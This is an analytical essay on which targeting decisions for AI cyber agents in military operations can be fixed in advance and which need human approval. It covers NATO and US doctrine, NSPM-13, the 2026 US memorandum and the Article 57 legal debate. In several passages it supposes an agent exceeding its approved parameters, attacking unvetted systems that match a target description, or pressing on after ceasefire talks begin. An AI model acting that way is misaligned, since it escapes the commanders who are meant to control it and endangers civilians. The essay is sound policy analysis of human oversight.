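# Which targeting decisions of a cyber agent can be fixed in advance and which need human approval

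## What has to be decided before a cyber operation may affect a system?

An offensive cyber operation is a military action in or through computer networks that is meant to produce an effect, such as shutting down a server, deleting files or locking an opponent's staff out of their accounts. Before it may affect any system, people in the attacking force have to carry out targeting, which means deciding which systems it may affect, how badly, and at what risk to everyone else who depends on them.

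Some states are now preparing to give part of the work to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps, choosing their own actions and using software tools. Australia, for example, plans to build AI-supported offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, according to *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, an occasional paper of the Australian Army Research Centre. Before an agent starts, people give it a tasking, which sets out its goal, targets, limits and permissions. The agent then makes many small choices that a human operator used to make. People can make some targeting decisions in advance and write them into the tasking, but they may have to make others during the operation. Telling which are which requires a fairly exact picture of what people decide, and when, in an operation without an agent.

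### From objective to order

The United States authorised Operation Glowing Symphony, an attack on the media network of the Islamic State group (ISIS), on 8 November 2016, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Operation Glowing Symphony (2016)*. Temple-Raston reported for NPR that a target list hung on the wall of the operations room, on a sheet of paper three feet by seven. Each number on the list stood for a specific target. One might be an editor in the media operation, with all the accounts, IP addresses and avatars he used, and the next a graphic designer or a cameraman. After the operators logged in, the commander said "Fire" to start the operation.

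The 2021 edition of *AJP-3.9*, NATO's doctrine for joint targeting, divides targeting into six phases. The United States applies broadly the same cycle to cyberspace operations, with additions described in *JP 3-12*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 doctrine for those operations.

Targeting begins with objectives. In NATO, the member governments, sitting as the North Atlantic Council, approve broad sets of targets and the rules of engagement, and the commander turns these into guidance for the staff. In the second phase, target development, analysts pick out individual entities and record what each one is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. For a network target, the American file should also contain the hardware and software configuration, the network address and any online personas attached to it. A board chaired by the commander, with operations, intelligence and legal staff,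 then validates or rejects the target. The board checks that the target still serves the commander's objectives, that it is lawful to target, and that the sources behind the file are credible. The resulting target list contains individually named systems that people have examined and approved for further planning.

The third phase involves matching each target with a means of affecting it and estimating the side effects. This is more delicate for cyber operations than for air strikes, because developers build a cyber tool on assumptions about the target system, such as its operating system, its software version, or sometimes the serial number of a particular piece of hardware. Where intelligence cannot confirm an assumption, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the gap as added risk. In the fourth phase, the commander decides. In NATO, the approved, prioritised list counts as a formal order to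 engage. In the fifth phase, execution, staff monitor the operation and direct changes. The sixth phase is assessing whether the effect occurred, what else was damaged, and whether to engage the target again.

Lawyers advise from the beginning, but the commander is responsible for the result. NATO wants formal records of decisions and advice, especially during target development and the commander's decision. It expects that cyber targets may need approval from a higher level than other targets. Member states also keep control of their own cyber tools throughout, so an alliance commander may have no authority over a national offensive operation.

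NATO calls it deliberate targeting when staff know the target exists, have validated it and have planned the action in advance. Some deliberate targets have a set time. Others are "on call", meaning the force has a plan and waits for the moment to use it. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that come up during the current operation, usually the current 24 hours. These are systems that analysts had partly studied but could not locate in time, or that nobody expected.

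In dynamic targeting, staff must still develop, validate and prioritize an unexpected target, but they have less time to do it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that fleeting targets in cyberspace are difficult to engage in most situations, because they are likely to cut across several commands' areas and to require planning with other agencies or allies. They recommend coordinating and deciding as much as possible in advance for the types of target that planners expect, so even dynamic targeting relies on earlier work.

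Rules of engagement and no-strike lists also limit what a force may do. Rules of engagement are orders that tell a force when, and within what limits, it may use force. They can be stricter than the law for policy reasons, but NATO states that targeting guidance can never be looser than the law. A no-strike list names objects that the force must leave alone because international law or policy protects them. The list can change during the operation.

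NATO also keeps a restricted target list, which is the more useful of the two lists for thinking about software. A restricted target is a lawful target that may be attacked only under certain conditions. Its entry must state precisely how the restriction works, how long it lasts and who may lift it. The first two items are close to what a configuration file would contain, while the third identifies a person who must be contacted to lift the restriction.

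No set of lists covers a whole network, though. A system does not become a target just because it is missing from the no-strike list, and NATO warns that even calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack, since a legal assessment has to come first. An unforeseen system is one that an agent encounters but that the planners never looked at, and so neither approved nor ruled out.

### Three judgments, and when the law requires them

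Strip away the boards and annexes and there remain three judgments that the law cares about most. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which states adopted in 1977. According to the ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the rules on the conduct of hostilities sit mainly there, with parallel customary rules that cover wars between states and civil wars alike. (The custom matters a good deal in this subject, because the United States never ratified the Protocol.)

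The first decision is whether this is the right system and whether it is a military one. Positive identification means reasonable certainty that the system about to be affected is a lawful military target. Article 48 of the Protocol contains the underlying duty to distinguish military objectives from civilian objects, the basic rule from which Queguiner derives more concrete obligations, and Article 52 defines a military objective. NATO splits positive identification into function and location. One look at a tank may settle both, but with a server, establishing one may not establish the other. American doctrine describes a network target in layers: the physical layer of machines and cables, the logical layer of addresses and connections, and the layer of online personas. The physical layer has a geographic location and therefore falls under a legal jurisdiction. The link to the physical world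 may first be lost at the logical layer, because an operator can be right about an address and still not know whose building the machine is in or who else is using it.

Proportionality is the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. Article 51 contains the rule, and Article 57 repeats it as a duty on those who plan and decide on attacks. To help judge proportionality, armed forces use a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm that an attack will do to civilians and civilian objects. Under US and NATO doctrine, this estimate can stop an attack but cannot authorise one, though outsiders often confuse it with the proportionality judgment itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the estimate to apply policy limits and keep it separate from the proportionality analysis that the law of war requires, and an operation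 has to pass both. NATO gives its commanders an approved level of collateral damage, but even within that level, the commander must decide for each target whether the expected harm would be excessive.

The third judgment concerns precautions in attack, which are the duties to verify targets, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. Article 57 sets out these duties, several of which apply only so far as they are "feasible". The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Principle of precautions* explains "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. In a network, a feasible precaution might be to study how the military and civilian parts connect, or to find out which machines serve a hospital. What is feasible therefore depends on what a force can do and know at the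 time, so a judgment that was correct during planning can later become wrong.

Timing also affects who carries the duty. One speaker at a round table in Sanremo described precaution as a continuous obligation that usually runs up to the execution of an attack and sometimes through it (International Institute of Humanitarian Law [IIHL], 2021). The speaker placed the duty on those who have both the authority and the practical capability to take the precaution. A human crew normally has someone at the console with at least the practical capability.

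These duties apply in armed conflict, and most of them apply only to "attacks". Article 57 begins with a wider duty of constant care for civilians, which covers every military operation, including movements and manoeuvres. The Cyber Law Toolkit adds that the greater the risk to civilians, the more care is required. States disagree about whether temporarily disabling a system without damaging it counts as an attack, and many cyber operations are of this kind.

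Outside armed conflict, a different body of law applies. The Australian paper discusses its parts, which are the prohibition on the use of force, the right of self-defence, the rule against intervening in another state's affairs, and sovereignty. Under this law, legality depends mostly on the nature and extent of the effects in the other state. NATO still requires a legal assessment before any targeting action in peacetime, and applies a principle of proportionality from general international law. The Joint Chiefs of Staff commit American forces to the law of war in all armed conflicts "and in all other military operations", although they are slightly less definite about which of its principles apply to which cyber operations.

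### What an agent changes

*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) cites Stuxnet as an early example of software that acts on its own in a foreign network. Stuxnet, a malicious program that came to light in 2010 in an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, needed human help to get inside. It then manipulated data without real-time instructions from its makers and reportedly damaged about a thousand centrifuges. The editors observe that cyber tools generally tend towards autonomy because people program them in advance for a particular task.

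The Australian paper presents this as reassuring. It treats autonomy as a form of control that people exercise before activation instead of continuously. On this view, offensive operations are the easier case because planners generally know the expected effects in advance, so designers can build the system to be lawful. The harder case is a defensive tool that automatically strikes back at whoever seems to be attacking.

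That reasoning works fairly well for Stuxnet, because its makers put all of its functions into the code, including how to recognise the systems it was meant to damage. It is weaker for an agent. The paper itself says that when a system uses machine learning, people set the high-level goal but nobody determines the exact low-level steps, and unintended effects become more likely. One low-level step in a cyber operation is choosing a route to the target, usually through other machines that each belong to someone. American doctrine calls the parts of cyberspace that an adversary owns or controls "red" and those that are neither red nor friendly "gray", and a route may cross both.

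When people run the operation, an operator picks those intermediate systems. A target list names end points and may contain little about the systems on the way. This does limited harm as long as a trained person is at the keyboard, sees that the next machine looks like a clinic's, and stops to ask. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider it essential that operators as well as planners consult legal counsel during both planning and execution. If an agent is given the same tasking, software chooses the route and the intermediate systems. A human still chooses the goal, but the person with authority over the operation may no longer be able to take a precaution when it is due, unless the system's designers have ensured that they can.

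There are broadly three ways to settle a judgment under these conditions.

People can make a decision beforehand and write it into the tasking as a list, a rule or a threshold, which makes it a pre-encoded judgment. Simple examples are a list of approved servers and the rule "do nothing to any machine on the no-strike list". A more ambitious form is the target description, a set of features by which the agent is to recognise targets that nobody has named individually. Armed forces already accept some encoding. For the defence of their own networks, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow for preplanned and preauthorised actions that particular conditions trigger, "executed either manually or automatically". For missions in foreign networks, they ask for careful control of effects, detailed planning, in-depth intelligence and coordination at the national level, and they do not mention automatic triggers.

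A higher official can also delegate the judgment by permitting a lower commander to approve a defined class of operations, as the presidential memorandum NSPM-13 provides for in the United States. NATO delegates decisions about civilian harm in this way. Its Council authorises a level of collateral damage for the operation. The supreme commander delegates that authority to the task force commander, but may withhold some of it. The task force commander then approves targets within the limit received, or delegates a lower limit to subordinates. If a target would exceed a commander's limit, the decision goes to someone with a higher one.

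Or the force can ask a person to allow or refuse a particular action while the operation is under way. The person's decision is called runtime approval.

Delegation is somewhat different from the other two because it settles who decides but not when. A commander with delegated authority may write a rule into the agent's tasking in advance or decide when the agent asks during the operation, and these are very different arrangements for the agent. Delegation does make asking easier, because one officer on shift can answer a question more easily than a cabinet can.

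### The maintenance server

In a hypothetical armed conflict between two states, one side wants to make an enemy air-defence unit's maintenance server unavailable for six hours. Analysts have studied the server, and the board has validated it as a target. The collateral damage estimate is low, the lawyers have no objections, and the commander has approved the operation. An agent receives the task and makes three discoveries while carrying it out.

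The server turns out to share a physical machine with a hospital's booking system. The planners were right about what the server does and which unit it serves, but the machine is a dual-use system, meaning that it serves both military and civilian users. For such objects, NATO asks for a decision on whether the object is a valid military objective in the current circumstances, followed by an assessment of proportionality. The estimate in the file was made for a standalone server, so it no longer applies to this attack. The harm from six hours without the booking system depends on facts the agent may be unable to see, such as whether the hospital can fall back on paper or whether urgent admissions run through the same software. There is also a question of precautions, since it may be possible to stop the military service and leave the booking system running.

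The agent also finds a second server, which is on no list and seems to do the same job. If it does, taking down the first one alone may achieve very little. An agent that works from a target list has to leave the second server alone, but one that works from a target description might attack it if its features match. That attack would rest on the agent's unconfirmed judgement about what the server does. In a human-run operation this would be dynamic targeting, with a quick round of target development and validation before anybody acted. The discovery also affects the decision that people have already made, even if the agent never touches the second server. The approved attack now offers less military advantage than the commander believed, and that advantage is one side of the proportionality comparison.

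In the last case, the planned routes are closed, and the only one left runs through a third country that is outside the war. None of the three judgments directly covers this. The target is right and there may be no harm to civilians, but using the route raises significant diplomatic issues, as well as questions about that country's sovereignty and the law of neutrality, which NATO leaves each member state to interpret for itself.

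Operation Glowing Symphony faced a similar problem. Some of the ISIS material sat on infrastructure in other countries, including American allies, which caused political trouble for policymakers, according to the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (2018). The Washington Times (2017), relaying the Washington Post, reported that Pentagon officials listed about three dozen countries besides Iraq and Syria that might be hosting ISIS servers. The United States notified about 15 of them, and the operation went after targets in only five or six. The task force meant to affect those servers, whereas the agent in the invented case would only pass through, and it is not obvious that passing through deserves the same treatment. But people had to decide in 2016 which countries to list, whom to tell and where to act, and an agent's planners could make the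 same decisions in advance for the countries they thought of.

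## What authority can be delegated before an operation starts?

The officials who had to settle those third-country questions in 2016 worked under Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), which President Obama signed in October 2012. The White House kept the directive secret, but The Guardian published it in June 2013 after receiving it from Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA). In *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI*, the privacy group EPIC (2025) writes that PPD-20 required agencies to collect approvals from various stakeholders before they launched a cyber attack.

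The leaked text also reserved for the President personally any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". That term covered loss of life, significant damage to property, retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to its foreign policy or economy.

PPD-20 directed the government to identify potential targets in advance, wherever an attack would offer a good balance of effectiveness and risk. The United States was therefore already choosing targets well before any operation, while senior officials kept the power to approve attacks. A government can choose a target early without giving anyone permission to attack it.

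### Moving approval down

In August 2018 President Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which remains classified. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a March 2020 speech that the memorandum allows the delegation of well-defined authorities to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on Cyber Command, citing the Department of Defense, also says the Secretary received additional authorities in 2018.

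All the more specific accounts come from outside the government. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, presents NSPM-13 as delegating the Secretary's own military powers so that Cyber Command can act with more agility. According to a trade summary, PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, the department and Cyber Command could start operations without prior White House approval. These accounts are compatible, since power may pass from the President to the Secretary and then to the commander, but they leave it unclear whether a cabinet member or a military officer gives final approval for an operation. They also omit which targets, effects and countries the delegation covers and when it expires. A planner would need these details to turn the delegation into an agent's tasking.

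Under a delegation of this kind, the White House approves a class of operations in advance and leaves decisions about individual cases to someone else. "Without White House approval" therefore means only that the White House did not approve the particular operation.

Congress moved in the same direction that month. The defence authorisation act for 2019 classed clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the covert action rules, which require a written presidential finding. Under section 1642 of the act, if the President and the Secretary of Defense find that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an active, systematic and ongoing campaign of cyber attacks against the United States, they may authorise Cyber Command to take "appropriate and proportional" action in foreign cyberspace to disrupt it.

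The Biden administration began an interagency review of NSPM-13 in 2022, and some members of Congress objected before it was finished. In November 2022, CyberScoop reported that Biden was about to approve a revision that left the Pentagon with most of its authority. In December 2025, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* cited four unnamed people who said the second Trump administration would re-examine the memorandum as part of its new cyber strategy. The strategy, released in March 2026, called for expanded offensive operations (Axios, *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term*, 2026).

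It is unclear whether NSPM-13 has changed since 2025. No completed revision is publicly known, but a classified memorandum can change without an announcement. A replacement might have a different number, because Trump's second administration restarted the numbering. According to EPIC, one of that administration's first eight memoranda, the new NSPM-6, was still secret in October 2025.

### What a review costs and what it catches

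The main argument for delegation is that it saves time. Operators can lose access to a foreign network when its owner updates the software, changes the passwords or replaces a machine, and some targets are only worth affecting for an evening. If a review takes three weeks, they may lose access before it ends. Delegating authority in advance also spares operators some of the coordination between agencies that, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, makes fleeting targets difficult to engage.

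Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who had co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to study cyber strategy, defended NSPM-13 in May 2022. In a statement that appears in WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2022), he argued that it balanced delegation and accountability well and that adversaries move too fast for more "speed bumps". He objected to extra oversight and interagency input "in the midst of the execution phase", which leaves room for substantial review earlier. The State Department can give its views while officials are defining the class of permitted operations without delaying the operations themselves.

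AI agents make the time argument stronger. A week of review adds little to an operation in which a human team needs two months to work through a network, but if an agent can do the same work in an afternoon, review takes up nearly all the elapsed time, and commanders will question the delay. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that AI is increasing the speed and scale of cyber operations. Sutton (2026) expects to automate activities "in lower risk areas" and move skilled people to harder work. That is a sensible division of labour, but someone has to decide which areas are lower risk before it can be built into software.

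Critics of NSPM-13 warned, in EPIC's summary, that it could lead to reckless use of cyber weapons, fuel conflicts with foreign governments or sabotage the work of other agencies. The last risk is probably the least obvious. Suppose an intelligence service has been reading the traffic on a server for two years, and a military team unaware of this wipes it. Even if the team identified the server correctly, harmed no civilians and followed its orders, the country has lost a valuable source. Or the server may belong to a company in an allied state whose government is about to sign a basing agreement, which the operation could jeopardize. In both cases, another department had the facts that would have stopped the operation. Interagency review is slow partly because it gathers such facts, so a delegation that removes the review also removes information that the commander has no other way to get.

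It is hard to say how often this happens. In his statement, Gallagher cites no operation that interagency review spoiled, and EPIC names no agency whose work suffered under NSPM-13. Secrecy probably explains both omissions. Mark Montgomery, the commission's former executive director, thought bringing the State Department back in would make things difficult for Cyber Command, but he conceded that only a botched operation would show whether the change had gone too far. Likewise, the harm from a missing review appears only after something has gone wrong.

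### The memorandum of August 2026

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum Trump signed on 12 August, delegates approval very differently. It sets up a programme in which vetted American companies, under federal control, may conduct surveillance and disruptive operations against foreign criminal groups. Because the programme is law enforcement and excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction, it is not a legal precedent for military operations. But the memorandum is public except for a classified annex, and it is far more detailed than anything public about NSPM-13.

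Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, hold the delegated authority. A company proposes an operation in a standard-format package. The directors must consult each other, review every package, and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. The programme's procedures must also include deconfliction, a check that the operation does not conflict with the work of other law enforcement bodies, the intelligence agencies, or the departments of State, Treasury and War (the former Department of Defense).

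The directors may not approve operations that produce "Critical Outcomes", meaning those likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. This list is shorter than the one in PPD-20, which also reserved operations likely to do serious damage to foreign policy. Under the new memorandum, two officials below cabinet rank can approve an operation that embarrasses an ally, if it passes deconfliction.

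If a company discovers that it has exceeded the approved parameters, it must stop the operation, carry out minimisation (limiting what it keeps and passes on about people who were not targets) and immediately notify the programme's coordination centre. The text's examples all involve the United States: a US person, a system located in the country, or a system that a US person controls. A company that comes to believe an approved operation may cause a Critical Outcome must also notify the centre immediately, but this clause does not expressly require it to stop. The operating procedures may add that requirement, since it would be odd to make a company stop for accessing a US system but only send a notification when it may be endangering a patient.

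Both duties depend on the company's staff noticing a problem. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, pointed out that companies have legal protection only if they follow the government's directions with no discretion of their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). A company is therefore in nearly the same position as a piece of software that receives a target, a set of limits and an instruction to stay inside them. But the White House also relies on the company's staff to recognise a situation that the approved package does not cover, since they have to "discover" the excess and form a "reasonable belief" about the danger.

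Written approval for each operation is not runtime approval either, because the directors sign before the operation begins. If the company then uses an agent, one signature may cover thousands of actions that the directors have never seen. *License to Hack?* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that agentic AI makes an operation more likely to exceed its approved parameters. It adds that criminals routinely work through third parties' machines, and that a company that disrupts an innocent party's systems could face civil claims. The lawyers' prediction about agentic AI is untested but plausible, because a detailed approval restrains an agent only as far as the agent can tell when it is exceeding the approved parameters.

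In the memorandum, the White House also set a default in advance for every case. Officials are to assume that a foreign group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This saves time, but the assumption will sometimes be wrong, because criminals and intelligence services in some countries share people and tools. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings about mistaken attribution and escalation between states.

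Other specialists doubted that the arrangement would be as fast as its supporters want. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology argued that giving companies more freedom to act makes them more likely to disrupt the government's own operations, while deconfliction uses up the time that this freedom was meant to save. He wanted both speed and deconfliction but could not see how the memorandum would achieve them together. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) raises the more basic question of how much companies may do themselves. The directors' delegated power covers operations "by personnel of their respective departments", which might mean that companies only propose targets and build tools while federal staff do the rest.

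The operating procedures, which were due within 60 days, by 11 October 2026, should answer that question. Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still moving to appoint the programme's leaders and had not resolved how to pay or protect the companies. No published procedures appear in news coverage up to early December. Some may never be published, because the workflow and the rules for choosing targets have to conform to the classified annex.

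The FBI's cyber strategy of September 2026 provides for agentic AI "subject to human review and legal controls", according to the summary in Mondaq's *Declassified*. That wording could refer to review before, during or after an operation.

### Britain approves classes of acts at the top

The United Kingdom shows that high-level approval does not have to be given case by case. Its National Cyber Force, which combines military and intelligence staff, described its methods in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023). The force promises operations that are "accountable, precise and calibrated", subject to ministerial approval and existing statutes, including the Intelligence Services Act 1994.

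Section 7 of that Act lets a Secretary of State authorise acts abroad that might otherwise make the person doing them liable under British law. The authorisation can cover one particular act or all acts of a specified description. It can carry conditions, and it lapses after six months unless the minister renews it. Before signing, the minister must be satisfied that the acts will be necessary and that arrangements exist to keep their nature and likely consequences reasonable.

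A British minister can personally give approvals that NSPM-13 reportedly leaves to the Pentagon, and a single approval can cover a whole class of acts. Under the American memorandum of August 2026, lower-ranking officials approve each operation separately. The seniority of the approver is therefore independent of how much one approval covers. For an agent, how much the approval covers probably matters more. A minister who approves "acts of this description" has decided less about any one machine than a junior official who approves one package containing six addresses.

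### From an authority to a permission

Delegating authority from a commander to an agent differs from delegating it from the President to the Secretary or from the Secretary to a commander, though it can look like the next step in the same chain. It differs because the President, the Secretary and the commander are people who each hold an office and can decide not to use its power.

Suppose a commander is authorised to disable servers that support enemy air defences, in one country, for up to six hours each, during the next 30 days. On the tenth day, the two governments open ceasefire talks. The next server on the list is still covered by the authority, but a competent commander would hold off and call headquarters. An agent with the same authority written into its software as four conditions would go ahead, because all four are still met. It would pause only if the planners had anticipated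 ceasefire talks and given it a way to detect them.

The commander also has to answer for the decision to a superior, who can ask for reasons, narrow the commander's authority, or remove the commander. People can switch an agent off or retrain it, but the responsibility stays with those who gave it the task. A commander who writes a rule into a tasking is therefore using delegated authority, not passing it on to the agent. The commander makes the judgment when writing the rule, and the agent applies it to whatever turns up later.

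One could object that modern agents are not tables of conditions. An agent built on a language model can read a paragraph about the commander's intentions, and it might well stop when it sees news of the talks. That may be a good reason to include the paragraph. But "stop if the political situation has changed significantly" is an instruction to make a judgment, and whoever wrote it has not settled the judgment beforehand. The agent will settle it, and at that moment nobody with delegated authority is deciding anything. (It is also fair to say that a tired officer can apply an authority as mechanically as any script. Having the power to think again is no guarantee of doing it.)

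Some parts of a delegated authority are easier to carry over into software than others. A time limit is the easiest, since an agent or the system that runs it can check a clock. Revoking a permission early is harder, because the message has to reach an agent that may be inside a hostile network with poor communications. A short permission that people must keep renewing is therefore safer than a long one with a recall signal. A six-month permission may fit a minister's schedule, but planners might prefer six hours for software that can act thousands of times a day.

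Geographic limits carry over only in part to a cyber agent. Planners can restrict the agent to certain network addresses and look up the country where each address is registered, with some error. The memorandum of August 2026 shows the limits of this method. Planners can use a lookup to estimate whether a system is located in the United States, but not whether a US person controls it, since a firm in Delaware may be renting a machine in Frankfurt. They can still decide in advance what the agent does when it cannot establish who controls a system. The White House chose a permissive default for uncertainty about a group's links to a government, but planners could choose a strict one here and order the agent to leave such systems alone.

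Planners can carry permitted effects over to an agent if they state them as actions. An agent without the access rights to delete files cannot delete them, whatever it concludes about the mission. But authorities tend to be written in terms of consequences, such as "likely to result in loss of life." Applying that phrase requires a forecast, because the same restart command may be harmless on one server and deadly on another, depending on who relies on it.

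When planners translate a delegated authority into a tasking, they are most likely to hand a decision to the agent unnoticed where the authority describes a class of target. An authority can say "servers that support enemy air defences" because a person will decide which servers those are. If planners replace the phrase with a target list, they have made that decision themselves. If they leave it in as a target description, the decision passes from the commander to the agent without anyone having formally delegated it. Section 1642 of the 2019 act contains both kinds of language. It names four countries, which software can store as a list, but it also uses the phrase "appropriate and proportional", which has no content until somebody applies it to a case.

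Interagency review is even harder to build into an agent in advance. If planners loaded every agent with the intelligence services' list of off-limits systems, an adversary who captured one agent would learn where those services are working. A safer design would keep the list off the agent and have the agent check each system against it remotely before acting. That requires a working connection and a list that the other agencies keep up to date. Even then, the check would cover only the conflicts those agencies had recorded, and could miss a diplomat's reason for leaving a server alone this week.

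## Does the law require a person to make these judgments?

Lawyers disagree about whether the law of armed conflict lets a commander make a judgment by writing a rule that an agent later applies to systems nobody has examined. They argue mainly over Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which covers precautions in attack. Their usual examples are autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Most of the debate is about drones and mines, but the article governs any attack, including one made with software.

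### Two readings of Article 57

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the law prescribes an analysis but not who or what must perform it. Jensen, an American law professor, wrote the article for a NATO research centre's project on autonomous cyber capabilities, so it deals directly with cyber tools. He argues that nothing in Article 57's list of precautions requires a human mind to do the analysis, and that states have never agreed on such a requirement. In his view, a system that does the analysis well enough therefore complies, and a state may field it once a weapons review, the legal check that states make on a new weapon, has shown that it can do the analysis to that standard.

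The United States has taken much the same view. Paul Ney, the Pentagon lawyer who later described NSPM-13 in public, told a conference in Israel in 2019 that there is "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". In his view, human control can be a useful means of following the law but should not become an end in itself. Jensen goes further and proposes holding machines to the best possible application of the rules, which could be a higher standard than any human can meet.

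His conclusion depends on the machine being good enough, and he does not claim that any machine is. He accepts that current technology lacks human-like judgment, and he knew of no public record of a fully autonomous cyber tool in use. He also concedes that the Article 57 duty to choose, among several possible targets, the one that endangers civilians least "inherently requires judgment", which the machine would have to supply.

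It is hard to see how a reviewer would establish that it can. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who points out that a system learns from precisely labelled examples, while the law's terms are vague, perhaps deliberately. If experts cannot agree which past attacks were proportionate, a developer has no reliable labels to train on and a reviewer has no answer key. Jensen regards such difficulties as technological or conceptual limits that create no legal bar. That is correct as far as it goes, but his argument relies on the weapons review, and the review needs something to measure against. (Reviewers could compare the machine with experienced commanders, although commanders disagree too.)

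The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, defends the opposite reading. The ICRC argues that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law works only through what people decide and do. Whether an object is a military objective, or whether expected harm is excessive, depends on values and circumstances that nobody can fully reduce to a formula. The ICRC concludes that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and must answer for the result. A machine may carry out technical tasks as part of this, but a person still has to judge whether the machine's process is adequate for the particular attack.

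The ICRC does not require a person to approve every strike by an autonomous weapon. It holds that an attack with such a weapon begins at activation, the last moment when a human decides anything. At that moment the user must assess every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and period in which it will be active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The user can do this only if strict limits have made the range of possible outcomes small.

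### The limits the ICRC wants

The ICRC wants states to write such limits into a new treaty. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain, and any that target people. The remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships. They could operate only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, with limits on duration, area and number of strikes. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off. Where that is not feasible, they would need a mechanism that destroys or neutralises them.

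Few targets in a computer network would meet these conditions. The air-defence unit's maintenance server in the earlier hypothetical is probably an ordinary computer that counts as a military objective because of how the enemy uses it. The hospital's booking system, which turns up on the same machine, is a civilian object. Under the ICRC's proposed limits, an autonomous weapon could not attack that server. On Jensen's reading, an agent could attack it if the agent could properly assess the harm to the hospital and found that the harm was not excessive.

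The ICRC's proposed limits would apply to a cyber agent only if it counts as an autonomous weapon. The ICRC excludes systems that only navigate by themselves or lock on to targets that people have already defined. It is concerned with weapons that strike whatever matches a "generalized target profile", which is similar to a target description given to a cyber agent. By analogy, the limits would not cover an agent that finds its own way to a server on a target list, but they would cover one that searches for anything resembling an air-defence server. The analogy is imperfect because a cyber agent may have to break into other people's property to reach its target, which a missile usually does not have to do.

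The ban on unpredictable weapons could still affect agents that work from a list. The ICRC considers weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning lets their functioning change after activation. An agent built on a language model may not learn in that sense during an operation, but its next step depends on what it reads in the target network. Planners may be unable to predict its route but still be fairly sure which server it will shut down, because they have given it no means of shutting down any other. The ICRC asks for a reasonable degree of certainty about effects. Restricting the agent's access rights might provide that certainty for the final target, but it would be harder to provide for the machines it passes through on the way.

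### Whom the treaty addresses

Article 57 places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a report for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, drew on a workshop of 27 legal experts from governments, international organisations and universities. One expert remarked that "the law does not bite on machines". When the experts explained why machines cannot take over these duties completely, their most common example of a rule that expressly addresses people was the phrase quoted above from Article 57.

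Jensen examines the phrase's drafting history. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, the Swiss delegation complained that the wording was unclear and might burden junior soldiers with a responsibility that belonged to their superiors. Delegates from Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden made similar comments. But most delegations wanted a single provision for every situation, including close combat, where a low-ranking officer may have to decide. Because the delegates were arguing about rank, the record is weak evidence for or against letting machines make these judgments. It does support Jensen's point that the duties fall on many people, from those who order an attack to those who carry it out.

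He adds an example from Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting. A fighter pilot receives a target that a team including a lawyer has already checked. Bad weather hides the target, so the pilot relies on the briefing and the aircraft's instruments to release the weapon. The pilot does no legal analysis and never sees what the weapon hits. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* is a 2017 restatement of the law on cyber operations by international experts, including Jensen. It describes a cyber operator in the same position, who delivers a tool to a particular part of a network without knowing what the target is. Such an operator has to verify only as much as is feasible.

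These examples show that the person who carries out an attack need not be the person who judges it. But in Ekelhof's case, the team and its lawyer had judged that particular target a few hours earlier in another building, and without them nobody would have examined it before the pilot dropped the bomb. The example therefore supports using an agent with a target list, but gives little support for using one with a target description.

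The treaty's wording establishes that the duties belong to people, but not that people must perform each step unaided, since attackers have always relied on instruments. The remaining dispute is over how much the person has to know about the particular attack. The ICRC requires an assessment of every strike that might follow, while Jensen is satisfied if the weapon has passed a review and commanders take responsibility for using it.

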